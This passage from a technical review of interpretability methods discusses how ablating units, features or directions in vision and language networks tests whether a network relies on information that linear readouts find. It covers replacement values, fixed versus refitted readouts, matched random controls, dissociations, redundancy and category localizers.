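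The choice of reference images also matters. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that replacing a unit's value with its mean, or with its value on another input, removes only information that varies across the reference inputs. If all the reference images show dogs, a unit that responds equally to all dogs will keep its usual value on pictures of dogs. That suits an experiment on dog breeds, but an experiment on telling dogs from cats needs reference images of both.

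*The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes mean ablation, which inserts an average activation, from swapping, which inserts real activations and averages their effects. When an experimenter removes several units, taking all the replacement values from the same image preserves the relationships between them. This matters in the three-unit example, where *A* = *s* + *n*, *B* = *n* and the best readout of *s* is *A* − *B*. The score is *R*², which is negative when a readout does worse than always guessing the average. If both values come from one other image, the readout gives that image's value of *s*, and *R*² is −1. If they come from two different images, the noise no longer cancels and *R*² falls to −9.

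### Effects on later layers

A unit in the final layer affects only the readout. Setting unit *c* to *v* instead of *h*(*c*) changes the score for class *k* by *w*(*k*, *c*)(*v* − *h*(*c*)), and the network's answer changes only if a different class then has the highest score. The one exception is a network that rescales the features before the readout, because removing a unit with a large value then changes all the others.

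Replacing an activation in an earlier layer affects all the later layers, which learned to handle the activations that real images produce. Their response to anything else is hard to predict. Zero is often outside the normal range, because some activations vary only slightly around a level far from zero. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports extreme cases in a large CLIP vision transformer, where a few activations are far larger than the rest and nearly the same for every image. Setting the two largest to zero greatly reduced accuracy on ImageNet, while setting them to their means made almost no difference. In a similar test on the language model LLaMA2-7B, zeros lowered average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while means lowered it only to 68.94%. Zero ablation would rank these activations among the most important in the network, though they carry almost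 no information about the input.

Zeroing can also make irrelevant components look necessary. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that all the components of a transformer read from and add to one shared list of numbers. Zeroing a component that the task doesn't use can therefore disturb later components that the task does use. When the researchers zeroed the components outside a chosen set, they had to keep a larger set to maintain good performance.

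Setting a unit to its mean isn't always safer than setting it to zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed growing numbers of channels from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, and found that setting channels to their means did more damage than setting them to zero. A likely reason is that many channels are inactive on most images. If a channel is 0 on 90% of images and 5 on the rest, its mean is 0.5, a value it never takes, while 0 is its most common value. It therefore helps to check how a unit's activations are distributed before choosing a replacement value.

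A value from another image is always one that the unit really takes, but its combination with the other units' values may still be abnormal. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show this geometrically in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the normal activations of two units fill a disc of radius *r*. Taking the first coordinate from the point (*r*, 0) and the second from (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the disc, 1.41*r* from the centre. Some swap will leave the normal region unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In the three-unit example, *A* − *B* normally has a standard deviation of 1, but swapping *B* alone raises it to 3.

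Abnormal combinations are harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but they can activate pathways that real inputs never use. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in language models and looked for interventions that produced the expected answer only through them. On one of their two tasks, an intervention's distance from normal activations was worse than chance at identifying these cases. Limiting later units to their normal ranges and checking whether the answer changed worked much better, but it was unreliable when each unit stayed within its range but the combination was abnormal. Checking that replaced activations look normal is therefore not enough to show that an intervention in an earlier layer is harmless.

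The drop in performance after ablation can also understate how much the intact network relied on a component, because later layers can partly compensate for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* describes this self-repair in language models.

### Fixed and refitted readouts

A *fixed readout* keeps the weights it had before the ablation, while a *refitted readout* is trained again on the remaining units. The table gives *R*² under both conditions in the three-unit example, where the original readout has weights of 1 for *A*, −1 for *B* and 0 for *C*. All three units have a mean of zero, so zero ablation and mean ablation are the same. When two units take values from another image, both values come from the same image.

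| Units removed | Refitted readout | Fixed readout, zero or mean | Fixed readout, values from another image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *C* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *B* | 0.556 | −3 | −7 |
| *A* | 0.5 | −4 | −9 |
| *A* and *B* | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| *A* and *C* | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| *B* and *C* | 0.2 | −3 | −7 |

Removing *C* costs nothing under any condition, although forward selection chose it first, because *A* and *B* are enough without it.

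*B* is useless alone, but removing it lowers *R*² from 1 to 0.556 even when the readout is refitted to *A* and *C*, which are both noisy measurements of *s*. If the readout stays fixed, it relies on *A* alone, including the noise that *B* used to cancel. Its squared error is then four times the variance of *s*, so *R*² falls to −3.

With a fixed readout, removing more units can improve the score. Removing *A* as well as *B* raises *R*² from −3 to 0, because an output that is always zero is a better guess than *s* plus a lot of noise. The size of the drop therefore doesn't measure how much information was lost.

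A drop in performance after ablation with a fixed readout shows that this readout relies on the ablated units. If the readout is the network's own output classifier, the drop shows that the network normally relies on those units to give its answers. A drop with a refitted readout shows that a linear readout can't recover the lost performance from the remaining units. If refitting restores performance, the remaining units hold enough information to do the task, but the network itself may not have been using them.

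Retraining part of the network after ablation is an even weaker test of what the original network relied on, because the later layers can learn new ways to do the task. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that a convolutional network that lost a quarter of the channels in one layer recovered almost all its accuracy after partial retraining.

The choice of constant makes no difference to a refitted readout on the final layer, because the readout's offset can adjust for it. Halving a unit's activations removes no information. In the three-unit example, a refitted readout doubles the weight on the halved *B* and keeps *R*² at 1, but with the fixed readout *R*² drops to 0. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) found that halving components' activations and zeroing them gave similar estimates of their importance when the rest of the model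 stayed fixed, which suggests that such estimates don't depend heavily on the replacement value. But they measure how much later computations depend on a component's usual activity, so they can be large even when no information has been lost.

### Matched random controls

Removing almost any large set of units will do some damage, so an ablation needs a comparison. A *matched random control* removes the same number of other units, chosen at random from those with similar activity. Similar activity matters because removing a unit from a fixed readout does more damage when the unit's variance is higher. Any active set would look important compared with random units that hardly ever respond.

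Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, used such controls in a language model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. In one task, the language model had to learn from the prompt which words went with which label. Using only examples that the intact model got right, the researchers found nine features that were active on at least 90% of the examples and set them to zero. Accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%.

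For comparison, they removed 20 other sets of nine features, matched to the original set by how often and how strongly the features were active. Accuracy after these ablations averaged 93.6%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The autoencoder had about 65,000 features, nearly all of them inactive on any given input, so removing nine chosen without matching would usually have had no effect.

An autoencoder doesn't reproduce the original activations perfectly, and this error could also lower accuracy. After zeroing the features, Hoang and colleagues therefore added back the difference between the original activations and their reconstruction, so that the ablation was the only change.

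They repeated the comparison on four tasks with three types of autoencoder. Removing the chosen features lowered accuracy more than removing the controls in all 12 cases, though in one case accuracy was still 95.7% without the chosen features, compared with 98.3% without the controls. The significance test compared each chosen set with the average of its controls, and with enough controls even a small difference becomes significant. Comparing each chosen set with the spread of its individual controls is more informative. The evidence is still strong by that standard, since accuracy without each chosen set was at least four standard deviations below the average for its controls.

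Hoang and colleagues caution that this result for the nine features together doesn't show that each one is necessary. One or two of them might account for most of the drop.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, turn this kind of comparison into a single number:

necessity = [accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the chosen set] / accuracy of the intact network.

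For the nine features, it is (93.6 − 18.4)/100, or about 0.75.

Control units can be matched too closely to the chosen units. If they also had the same weights in a fixed readout, removing them would do about as much damage by construction. The experimenter should match the controls on properties that could confound the comparison, such as the overall level of activity, but not on the property being tested.

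### Curves over set size

An ablation test that removes only one number of units can be misleading. Removing five units may have no effect because other units can replace them, while removing 400 may reduce performance on every task to chance. It is better to remove increasing numbers of units and plot performance at each step. Morcos and colleagues drew such curves for units removed in random order, averaging over ten orders.

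One can remove a task subset's units in the order forward selection chose them and compare the resulting performance curve with curves for matched random orders. The gap between the curves shows at which set sizes the choice of units matters. When one refits the readout, a long flat stretch followed by a sharp fall is a sign of redundancy. For example, if a layer had ten copies of every useful unit, performance wouldn't fall until all ten copies of one unit had been removed.

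### Removing each task's units and scoring every task

A matched control can show that a set of units is unusually important, but not that it is important for one task in particular. To test whether the effect is specific to a task, the experimenter removes each task's subset in turn and measures accuracy on every task each time. The table shows an invented result, in percentage points of accuracy lost.

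| Units removed | Loss in face identification | Loss in object naming |
|---|---|---|
| 50 units selected for faces | 31 | 4 |
| 50 units selected for objects | 5 | 22 |
| 50 matched random units | 4 | 3 |

The first row is a *single dissociation*, in which removing a set of units harms one task far more than another. The first two rows together form a *double dissociation*, because removing the second set produces the opposite pattern. Losses should be compared down each column, because the two tasks may differ in difficulty and in how their scores behave. A loss of 31 points in one task therefore isn't directly comparable with a loss of 22 in the other.

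A single dissociation, where an ablation harms one task but not another, is weak evidence that the deleted units are specialised, because the harmed task may simply be more fragile. For example, deleting 480 of the face network's 512 units at random ruins its viewpoint estimates but not its identification of people, even though the units weren't chosen for their role in viewpoint. Greater fragility can't explain a double dissociation, where one ablation harms only the first task and another harms only the second.

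Even a double dissociation can be misleading if the readouts are fixed. If two tasks' readouts rely on different copies of the same unit, removing either copy harms only one task, even though both tasks use the same information. If the readouts are refitted after each removal, neither removal has any effect. A double dissociation therefore supports the claim that two tasks need different information only if it remains after refitting.

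Li and Subramani made this kind of comparison for six tasks in five language models, leaving the rest of each model fixed. They defined a task's *specificity gap* as the loss from removing its own set minus the average loss on that task from removing the other tasks' sets. For sets made of attention heads and MLP blocks, the average gap was only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on how they chose the sets. Removing most of these sets still did clearly more damage than removing matched random ones, but it harmed nearly every task.

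For sets of individual neurons, the gap was much larger, at 29.4 or 26.8 points. The sets for different tasks overlapped very little, except for two tasks from the same collection of science questions. Averaging over the other tasks can hide such a pair, so a full table is more informative than the gap alone.

When two sets overlap, removing the shared and unshared parts separately shows which part matters. Li and Subramani did this for the heads and blocks. Removing the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the parts that belonged to only one task usually harmed other tasks at least as much as that task, so belonging to only one task's set was poor evidence of specialisation. Addition was again the exception, as its own part accounted for 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

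### Why removing single units can understate their importance

If *k* exact copies of a unit share a total weight *w* equally in a fixed readout, replacing one copy with its mean raises the squared error by only *w*²σ²/*k*². The increases from removing each copy separately add up to *w*²σ²/*k*, but removing all the copies together raises the error by *w*²σ². The separate tests therefore underestimate the group's importance by a factor of *k*. With ten copies of *B* in the three-unit example, removing one lowers *R*² from 1 to 0.96, and removing all ten lowers it to −3. If the readout is refitted, removing any nine of them does not lower *R*².

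Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, found a similar pattern in a small language model. One unit distinguished common function words and punctuation from content words, but removing it hardly changed the model's predictions. Larger parts of the model were redundant too. Removing a certain block of units from every layer at once raised the model's prediction error by 5.16 nats (a unit of information), while the increases from removing it separately from each layer added up to only about 3.5 nats.

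*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* found that removing some pairs of units from a small digit-recognition network also did more damage than the two separate removals combined. Two units can show this effect without carrying the same information. If the right class leads by 5 points and two unrelated units each contribute 3 points to that lead, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, but removing both makes it wrong.

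A simple remedy is to remove correlated units together, one group at a time. This finds near copies but misses more complicated substitutes, such as several units that can supply another unit's information only in combination.

Another option is to run forward selection, remove the chosen units, and repeat the process on those that remain until no sufficient set is left. The number of successful rounds shows how many separate sets can do the task, although a different search might find more. In the imaginary layer with 50 groups of ten interchangeable units, ten rounds would each find a perfect set. Performance would stay perfect until the tenth set was removed, when no units would be left.

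Removing the set of units that performs a task best doesn't always do the most harm. In the three-unit example, *A* and *B* are the best pair, but removing them still leaves *C*, with an *R*² of 0.5. Forward selection returns *C* and *A*, a worse pair for reading *s*, but removing that pair leaves only *B*, with an *R*² of 0.

### Removing a direction

A third remedy is to remove a direction from all the units at once. If *u* is a vector of length 1 and *h* is the list of activations with their means subtracted, projecting out *u* replaces *h* with

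*h* − (*u* · *h*)*u*.

An obvious choice for *u* is the direction of the readout's weights. In the three-unit example, this removes *A* − *B*, and *R*² with the fixed readout falls to 0. Refitting the readout still gives an *R*² of 0.515, mostly because the ablation doesn't change *C*.

A more thorough choice is the vector of the units' covariances with *s*, which are 1 for *A*, 0 for *B* and 1 for *C*. Projecting out this direction leaves every linear combination of the units uncorrelated with *s*, so no linear readout can achieve an *R*² above 0. For a task with two classes, the corresponding direction is the difference between the classes' average activations. A task with *k* classes may require removing up to *k* − 1 directions.

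Oskin tested the distinction between function words and content words by projecting out the corresponding direction in the first layer. This raised the prediction error 148 times as much as projecting out a random direction of equal length. Part of that difference may arise because random directions often carry less of the layer's activity, so a control matched for variance would give stronger evidence. The damage was also 1.6 times as large at function words, which suggests that the direction matters for that distinction in particular. Oskin concluded that researchers should ablate directions in a redundant network, because removing single units systematically understates their importance.

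Removing a direction does little to identify the units a task depends on, because a direction usually involves many units. In the face network, projecting out the difference between the average activations for male and female faces would test whether a linear readout needs that direction to classify gender. But it wouldn't single out a small set of units, because most units in the layer contribute to the difference.

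## Removing the units that a readout relies on

A full test of whether selected units are also necessary would run forward selection for several tasks, compare the selected sets, and remove each set in turn, with random sets as controls. Two studies of language models come close to this. Li and Subramani compared six tasks. Hoang and colleagues found that some of their selected features recurred across tasks that the model learned from examples in the prompt, while the features selected for recalling facts were distinct from these. But they chose features by how often each was active, without checking whether a readout could do the task from them. Experiments on vision networks have covered other parts of the sequence.

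### Selecting again after removing the best features

The forward search by Saffar and colleagues kept the best 34 feature maps and discarded the other 734. In *Neural network fast-classifies biological images using features selected after their random-forests-importance*, Balluet, Sizaire and colleagues (2020) instead discarded the best features in a small convolutional network and kept the rest. They wanted a microscope that could recognise the stages of cell division quickly enough to react to them. Their 159 images showed single cells, with about 20 images in each of eight classes.

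The network had three convolutional layers. The researchers took the 5,184 outputs of the last layer before the fully connected one and used a random forest as the readout. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, here 1,000, that vote on the answer. A feature's importance is measured by how many more mistakes a tree makes when that feature's values are shuffled among images the tree wasn't trained on.

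The experiment had four steps:

1. Train a forest on all the features and rank them by importance.
2. Repeatedly discard the least important features and train a new forest, then keep the set that classifies best. Do this for ten random divisions of the images.
3. Remove 100 features that ranked among the most important and that at least four of the ten searches had selected.
4. Run the whole search again on the remaining 5,084.

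This is a form of backward elimination, and the readout is refitted throughout. The table gives averages and standard deviations over the ten searches.

| | All features available | 100 best features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the best set | 88 ± 48 | 108 ± 124 |
| Accuracy | 72 ± 2% | 71 ± 2% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.948 ± 0.006 | 0.945 ± 0.005 |

Guessing would give about 12.5%. One percentage point of 159 images is between one and two images, so the removal did no measurable harm. Removing random features as a control would add little, because it could hardly have done less damage. The 100 best features were therefore unnecessary for a refitted forest, and the layer contained at least two separate sets of roughly 100 features that worked equally well for the task.

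The first round of searches also showed some early signs of this redundancy. When Balluet and colleagues fixed the set size at 88, the ten searches selected 275 different features, and only 18 appeared in all ten sets. In the second round, with 108 features per set, the searches selected 303 different features, and 22 appeared in every set.

Part of the redundancy may be trivial. A layer in such a small network is unlikely to have 5,184 channels, so the features almost certainly include each channel's value at many positions in the image. Neighbouring positions in a channel's map tend to have similar values, so removing one leaves much the same information in the other. Removing whole channels would be a stricter test.

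Balluet and colleagues concluded that one could prune such a network without considering how important its nodes are for classification. Their experiment does not establish this, because a new forest classified the images after each removal. The network's own output layers would have kept their old weights and might have done much worse.

An earlier part of the same study shows how much the type of readout can matter. Before using a network, the researchers classified the cells from 1,025 hand-designed measurements, grouped into sets that described texture, shape and brightness. They then excluded every group that took more than 20 milliseconds to compute, including the two that best separated the classes. With a linear readout, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 52.2%. A random forest reached 81.8% with all the measurements and 83.6% with 12 of the fast groups.

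Balluet and colleagues inferred that nonlinear combinations of the remaining measurements can replace the lost ones. This is plausible, but the linear readout also had fewer groups available. To avoid overfitting, they limited its selection to seven groups, and the final readout used three. Unlike the forest, the linear readout depended on the two slow groups, and it isn't clear how much of this difference comes from nonlinearity and how much from the forest's nine extra groups.

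*Object recognition in primates* (2024) reports similar redundancy in a model of V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Removing the filters with large readout weights lowered performance only a little, because the remaining filters compensated. The filters were grouped into channels tuned to different spatial frequencies, from coarse to fine detail. Removing two channels also had little effect unless they were the two tuned to the finest detail, apparently because either of these could compensate for the loss of the other. However, the fine-detail channels contained more filters, so removing both also took away more of the model.

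### When the readout stays fixed

A fixed readout can't reweight the remaining features to compensate, so removing heavily weighted features should do more damage. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained a linear readout to name actions from a video model's sparse autoencoder features, then set the features with the largest weights to zero and left the readout unchanged. Removing the top 50 lowered accuracy from 19.1% to 16.3%, while removing 50 random features left it at 19.2%. With two other ways of training the autoencoder, removing the top 500 lowered accuracy from 19.3% to 8.5% in the first case and by 9.4 points in the second.

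The researchers concluded that those training methods concentrate the readout's weight on fewer features. The numbers support this, but they are only weak evidence of whether the features are necessary for recognising actions, because a new readout trained on the remaining features might have recovered much of the lost accuracy.

Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017), in *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, selected units with one model and tested them in another. They wanted to find the filters that matter for each class and use them to explain the network's predictions. For each training image, they computed one number per filter, the length of the vector formed by its responses at all positions. They rescaled these numbers within each layer so that layers with many filters wouldn't dominate, then joined them into a single list *x*, leaving out the layers closest to the output.

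They then fitted a linear readout for each class with a lasso constraint, which capped the sum of the absolute weights at μ. With μ = 10, the method selected between 46 and 248 filters for each of four image collections: handwritten digits, the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, 13 kinds of cat, and photographs of people in 12 cities.

Oramas and colleagues set the selected filters to zero in the original network and measured the accuracy of its own classifier. Accuracy dropped more than when they removed random filters from the same layers. The test didn't use the lasso readout, so the drop couldn't simply reflect that readout's weights. The filters that best predicted the classes in that separate linear model were therefore, on the whole, filters that the network itself relied on.

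The random filters matched the selected ones only in layer, and the lasso favours active filters. If two filters carry the same information but one has responses ten times as large, that one needs only a tenth of the weight and so counts a tenth as much toward the limit μ. The random filters were therefore probably less active on average than the selected ones, which makes them a weak control.

The researchers also compared a selection from all the layers with one from the convolutional layers alone. Removing the first did more damage, and they took this as evidence that the fully connected layers contain important information. They are probably right, but the first selection was also larger in two of the four collections, with 248 filters against 180 in one and 46 against 28 in the other. Fully connected layers are also nearer the output, so fewer later layers could compensate for a loss.

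### Dividing a layer by selectivity and activity

If readouts found the units a network relies on, the groups of units that are best for reading out a class should also be the most damaging to remove. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) tested this directly in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, using four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. They used 2,500 images from 50 classes for AlexNet and a subset of eight classes for the others.

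They took one class at a time, for example the junco, a small bird. For every unit in a layer, they computed the average activation on juncos, *a*(junco), and on a random selection of other images, *a*(other). Two quantities then describe the unit, up to a constant factor:

selectivity = *a*(junco) − *a*(other)

magnitude = *a*(junco) + *a*(other).

They sorted the layer's units by selectivity and cut the list into four equal strips. They then sorted each strip by magnitude and cut it into four again, which gives a 4 × 4 grid of cells, each with one sixteenth of the layer's units. In a layer of 4,096 units, a cell would have 256. Since all the cells in a layer are the same size, they serve as controls for one another.

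Each cell received two scores. The first was the accuracy of a linear readout trained to recognise the class from that cell's units alone. For the second, the researchers set all the cell's units to zero, ran images of the class through the network, and counted how many places the right answer fell in the network's ranking of the classes. They called this the *rank deficit*. If the network ranked "junco" first before the ablation and 41st after it, the deficit is 40.

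The two scores followed different patterns across the grid. Readouts were most accurate in the cells with the highest selectivity and in those with the lowest, where units respond more to other things than to the class. But removing the units with the lowest selectivity did not affect the network's ability to identify the class. The rank deficit was by far the largest for the cell with the highest selectivity and magnitude, and removing units in neighbouring cells did much less damage.

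This pattern held on average in all four networks, although the size and location of the damage varied a good deal. In AlexNet, removing the most important cell for bookcases, in the third convolutional layer, pushed the right answer down by nearly 300 places. For juncos, the most important cell was in the penultimate layer, and the drop never exceeded 60 places. In MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, several other cells also mattered. Hayne and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, causes this by spreading information about a class across more units. They name MobileNetV2 and VGG16 as the networks that use it, but VGG16 normally has no batch normalisation, so the explanation fits better if they meant ResNet101.

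Hayne and colleagues concluded that methods based on linear readouts may find directions that have minimal effect on the network's performance. However, some of the mismatch comes from setting units to zero and testing only on images of the class. Three hypothetical units that distinguish juncos from other images equally well can illustrate this.

| | Unit P | Unit Q | Unit R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation on juncos | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
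| Average activation on other images | 1 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Selectivity | 4 | 0.4 | −4 |
| Change on a junco image when set to zero | −5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Change on a junco image when set to the mean | −4 | −0.4 | +4 |

The last row uses the mean over all images, which is close to the mean over other images because juncos are rare.

A readout uses activity in unit R as evidence that an image is not a junco. Setting R to zero on pictures of juncos changes nothing, because it is already at zero. Replacing R with its mean would change its activation as much as the same replacement changes unit P's, and might do as much damage. Removing R could also make the network mistake other birds for juncos, but the rank deficit for juncos wouldn't include those errors. The experiment could therefore hardly have detected the importance of units that are selective against the class.

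The result for units like Q is more informative. A new readout can give Q ten times the weight of P and use both equally well. But the network's next layer has fixed weights, so a weak unit has little effect unless its outgoing weights are large. The scale of a unit's activations therefore affects the damage from ablation but not readout accuracy, which probably explains much of why selectivity and activity together predicted the damage better than selectivity alone.

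### Units chosen to be sufficient for two tasks

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, selected a set of units sufficient for each task and then tested whether that set was also necessary for it. They used recurrent networks, which process inputs in sequence, trained on 11 simple tasks from cognitive psychology. In one task the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in another it had to report which of two stimuli was stronger.

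They transformed the network's activations *h* into a new list *z* = *Qh* and divided *z* into three blocks, one for each of these two tasks and one for everything else. They trained *Q* together with two linear readouts, so that each task's block was enough to perform that task. In the strictest version, *Q* could only reorder the units, which amounts to choosing a set of units for each task. In looser versions, it could rotate the activations or apply a more general linear transformation. They then set one block to zero at every time step, converted the result back into activations, and measured accuracy on both tasks.

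They then scored the strength of the double dissociation. In networks whose units used the softplus activation function, every version gave a clear double dissociation, with scores of 0.59 to 0.73. In networks with the tanh function, the scores depended on the version:

- 0.00 when they assigned units by how much each unit's activity varied in each task
- 0.08 when they trained the assignment of units for sufficiency
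- 0.37 with a rotation
- 0.47 with a more general linear transformation

In the tanh networks, training the sets to be sufficient did almost nothing to make them selectively necessary. The two tasks still depended on partly separate directions, but the separation was weaker than in the softplus networks using units alone.

Saha and colleagues also divided the penultimate layer of vision models into one block for the content of an image and one for its artistic style. They present this too as evidence from ablation, but for vision models they instead looked for each image's nearest neighbours within one block and checked whether the neighbours shared its content or its style. This test shows only what information each block holds.

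### Information that a network holds but does not use

Readouts can find information that a network doesn't use, and the clearest recent examples involve models that do more than classify images. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. Linear readouts from the late layers identified the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy in every model that accepted instructions. Yet one of these models, π0.5, did a task in 29 of 30 trials when told not to do it.

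Whether a model used the instruction depended on the scene. On one set of tasks, a model called OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 100% of trials with the correct instruction and in 96% with none. On another set, where the scene didn't show the goal, removing the instruction cut its success rate from 98% to 12%. A test of necessity therefore applies only to the images or scenes used in it.

The effect of removing a feature also depended on how it was chosen. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on π0.5 and first chose the feature that best distinguished tasks involving a given concept, such as opening something, from other tasks. Removing it left the success rate at 93%. They chose a second feature using a linear readout of the robot's movements, and removing that one lowered the success rate by 14 points. They explain that the second feature tracked the robot's step-by-step movements and carried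 little information about concepts.

The top feature for each concept had perfectly separated the tasks that used the concept from those that didn't, but with only ten tasks, this is weak evidence that the feature represents the concept. A feature that ranked the ten tasks in random order would put the two that involve opening something at the top 1 time in 45, and an autoencoder has thousands of features to choose from.

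The drop of 14 points is also hard to judge without knowing how large a drop removing random features would cause. In most layers of the part of π0.5 that generates movements, removing a single feature cut success by at least half in 40% or more of the combinations tested. In three of the other models, this happened in fewer than 10% of combinations at almost every layer. Removing a feature from a model as fragile as π0.5 can therefore cause failures that have little to do with the feature's supposed role.

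Two studies of vision-language models, which answer questions about images, tested autoencoder features for spatial reasoning, such as judging whether one object is behind another. Both included general questions as a control. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) studied PaliGemma 2. One rule ranked features by how much more often they were active on spatial questions. Its top ten were active on every spatial question, but removing them changed accuracy by an average of only 0.22 points. The paper's own rule found features whose removal lowered accuracy by 10.11 points. When the researchers left out the part of their rule meant to find features adapted to visual input, removing the selected features hurt spatial performance more, but performance on general questions also fell by 24 to 26%. If the study had tested only spatial questions, this reduced rule would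 have looked better than the full one.

*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that removing the top spatial features one at a time lowered accuracy on spatial questions by 9 to 16 points and on general questions by at most about one point. Removing random features had effects near zero or in no consistent direction. The comparison with general questions is biased towards finding that the features are specific to spatial questions, because the researchers tested each feature on the spatial questions that activated it most, and a feature has more effect where it is more active. Testing on non-spatial questions that activate the feature equally strongly would show whether its role is really spatial.

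The most direct comparison between a readout's features and a model's comes from a language model. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They started with an existing linear readout for truth and an autoencoder with 16,384 features, and ranked the features in two ways:

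- by how closely the feature's direction aligns with the readout's weights
- by how strongly a small change in the feature affects the model's preference for "True" over "False"

The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 features. That is about 20 times as many as expected by chance, but the Jaccard index is only 0.06. The researchers then removed equal-sized sets of three kinds of features: those near the top of both rankings, those near the top of the readout's ranking only, and random ones. Removing 16 shared features changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it on 27%. Removing readout-only features changed about 6% of answers, and removing random ones changed 1%. The readout's own output shifted more when the researchers removed the readout-only features (24%) than when they removed the shared ones (5%).

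The difference between shared and readout-only features was smaller in a stricter test. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half, the shared features changed 12.2% of answers and the readout-only features 8.5%, compared with 1% for random features. It is unsurprising that the shared features had a larger effect, since the second ranking already estimates each feature's effect on the answer.

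The role of the shared features is also unclear. In one test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The researchers took this consistency as a sign that the features drive the answer. But zeroing features can shift every answer in the same direction, so replacing them with their means would better test whether the model uses them to tell true statements from false ones.

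Taking activity into account helped, as it did in the networks that Hayne and colleagues studied. A feature can align closely with a readout's weights and still contribute nothing because it is rarely active. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by both alignment and activity, removing them changed 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 most closely aligned features.

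## Removing the units that prefer one category

Neuroscientists have a way to choose units without a readout or a search, called a *localizer*. They show pictures of faces, scenes and objects to a person in a brain scanner and look for parts of the cortex that respond most strongly to one category. This is how they found the fusiform face area, which responds most to faces, and the parahippocampal place area, which responds most to scenes. An experimenter can do the same with a network by showing it the pictures, recording every unit, and selecting the units that respond most to faces.

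A localizer finds units that prefer one category, but that preference alone doesn't show that any task depends on them. Researchers have tested whether a task does by removing the units, and their results seem at first to conflict.

### How a localizer works in a network

In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) trained AlexNet on ImageNet photographs without their labels. Their training method, Barlow Twins, rewards the network for giving similar features to two altered copies of the same image and penalises features that duplicate one another. The method does not refer to faces or any other category.

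Their localizer for faces had three steps:

1. Show the network 288 grayscale pictures each of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written characters, plus 144 scrambled pictures.
2. For each unit, run a t-test comparing its responses to faces with its responses to each of the other kinds.
3. Keep the units that respond significantly more to faces in all five comparisons, after correcting for the number of tests.

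They did the same for bodies, scenes and words. In fc6, a layer of 4,096 units near the output, 35.7% of the units (about 1,460) preferred one of the four categories, so a localizer doesn't necessarily return a small set. In the convolutional layers, they counted each position in a channel's map as a separate unit instead of averaging over the map.

A t-test can detect very weak preferences if there are enough pictures. With 288 pictures in each of two categories, *t* is 12 times the difference between the unit's average responses, measured in standard deviations. A difference of 0.3 standard deviations gives *t* = 3.6, which is significant at the 0.001 level even though the two sets of responses overlap by 88%. Most of the units that Prince and colleagues found had stronger preferences than this. The average *t* for face units was 9.3, a difference of roughly 0.8 standard deviations.

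Some category preferences depend on the particular pictures used to find them. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, found face-selective units in an AlexNet with randomly shuffled weights. Prince and colleagues also found category preferences in 14.6% of the fc6 units of an untrained network. These preferences disappeared with a second set of pictures, which were in colour and showed more varied objects, while the trained network's preferences remained. A localizer therefore needs a second set of pictures for the same reason that forward selection needs held-out images.

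### The class selectivity index

For a network that names many classes, researchers often give each unit a single score instead. Morcos and colleagues adapted one from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_other) / (μ_max + μ_other),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class it responds to most and μ_other is its average over all the other classes. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. A unit that responds twice as strongly to its best class as to the others scores 1/3. The formula assumes that activations are never negative. That is true in most convolutional networks, which set negative values to zero, but not for the token coordinates of a vision transformer.

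The index does not measure how active a unit is. A unit that averages 0.06 on one class and 0 on the rest has a selectivity of 1, while a unit that averages 6 on one class and 4 on the rest has a selectivity of 0.2. Setting the second unit to zero changes the input to the next layer far more, which fits the results of Hayne and colleagues.

A unit can also have a low index and still carry a lot of information about the class. CIFAR-10 has six classes of animals and four of vehicles. A unit that outputs 1 for every animal and 0 for every vehicle has a selectivity of only 0.29, because five of the nine other classes also activate it. Yet it provides 0.97 bits of information about the class, about twice as much as a unit that responds to a single class (0.47 bits).

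### The dispute over selective units

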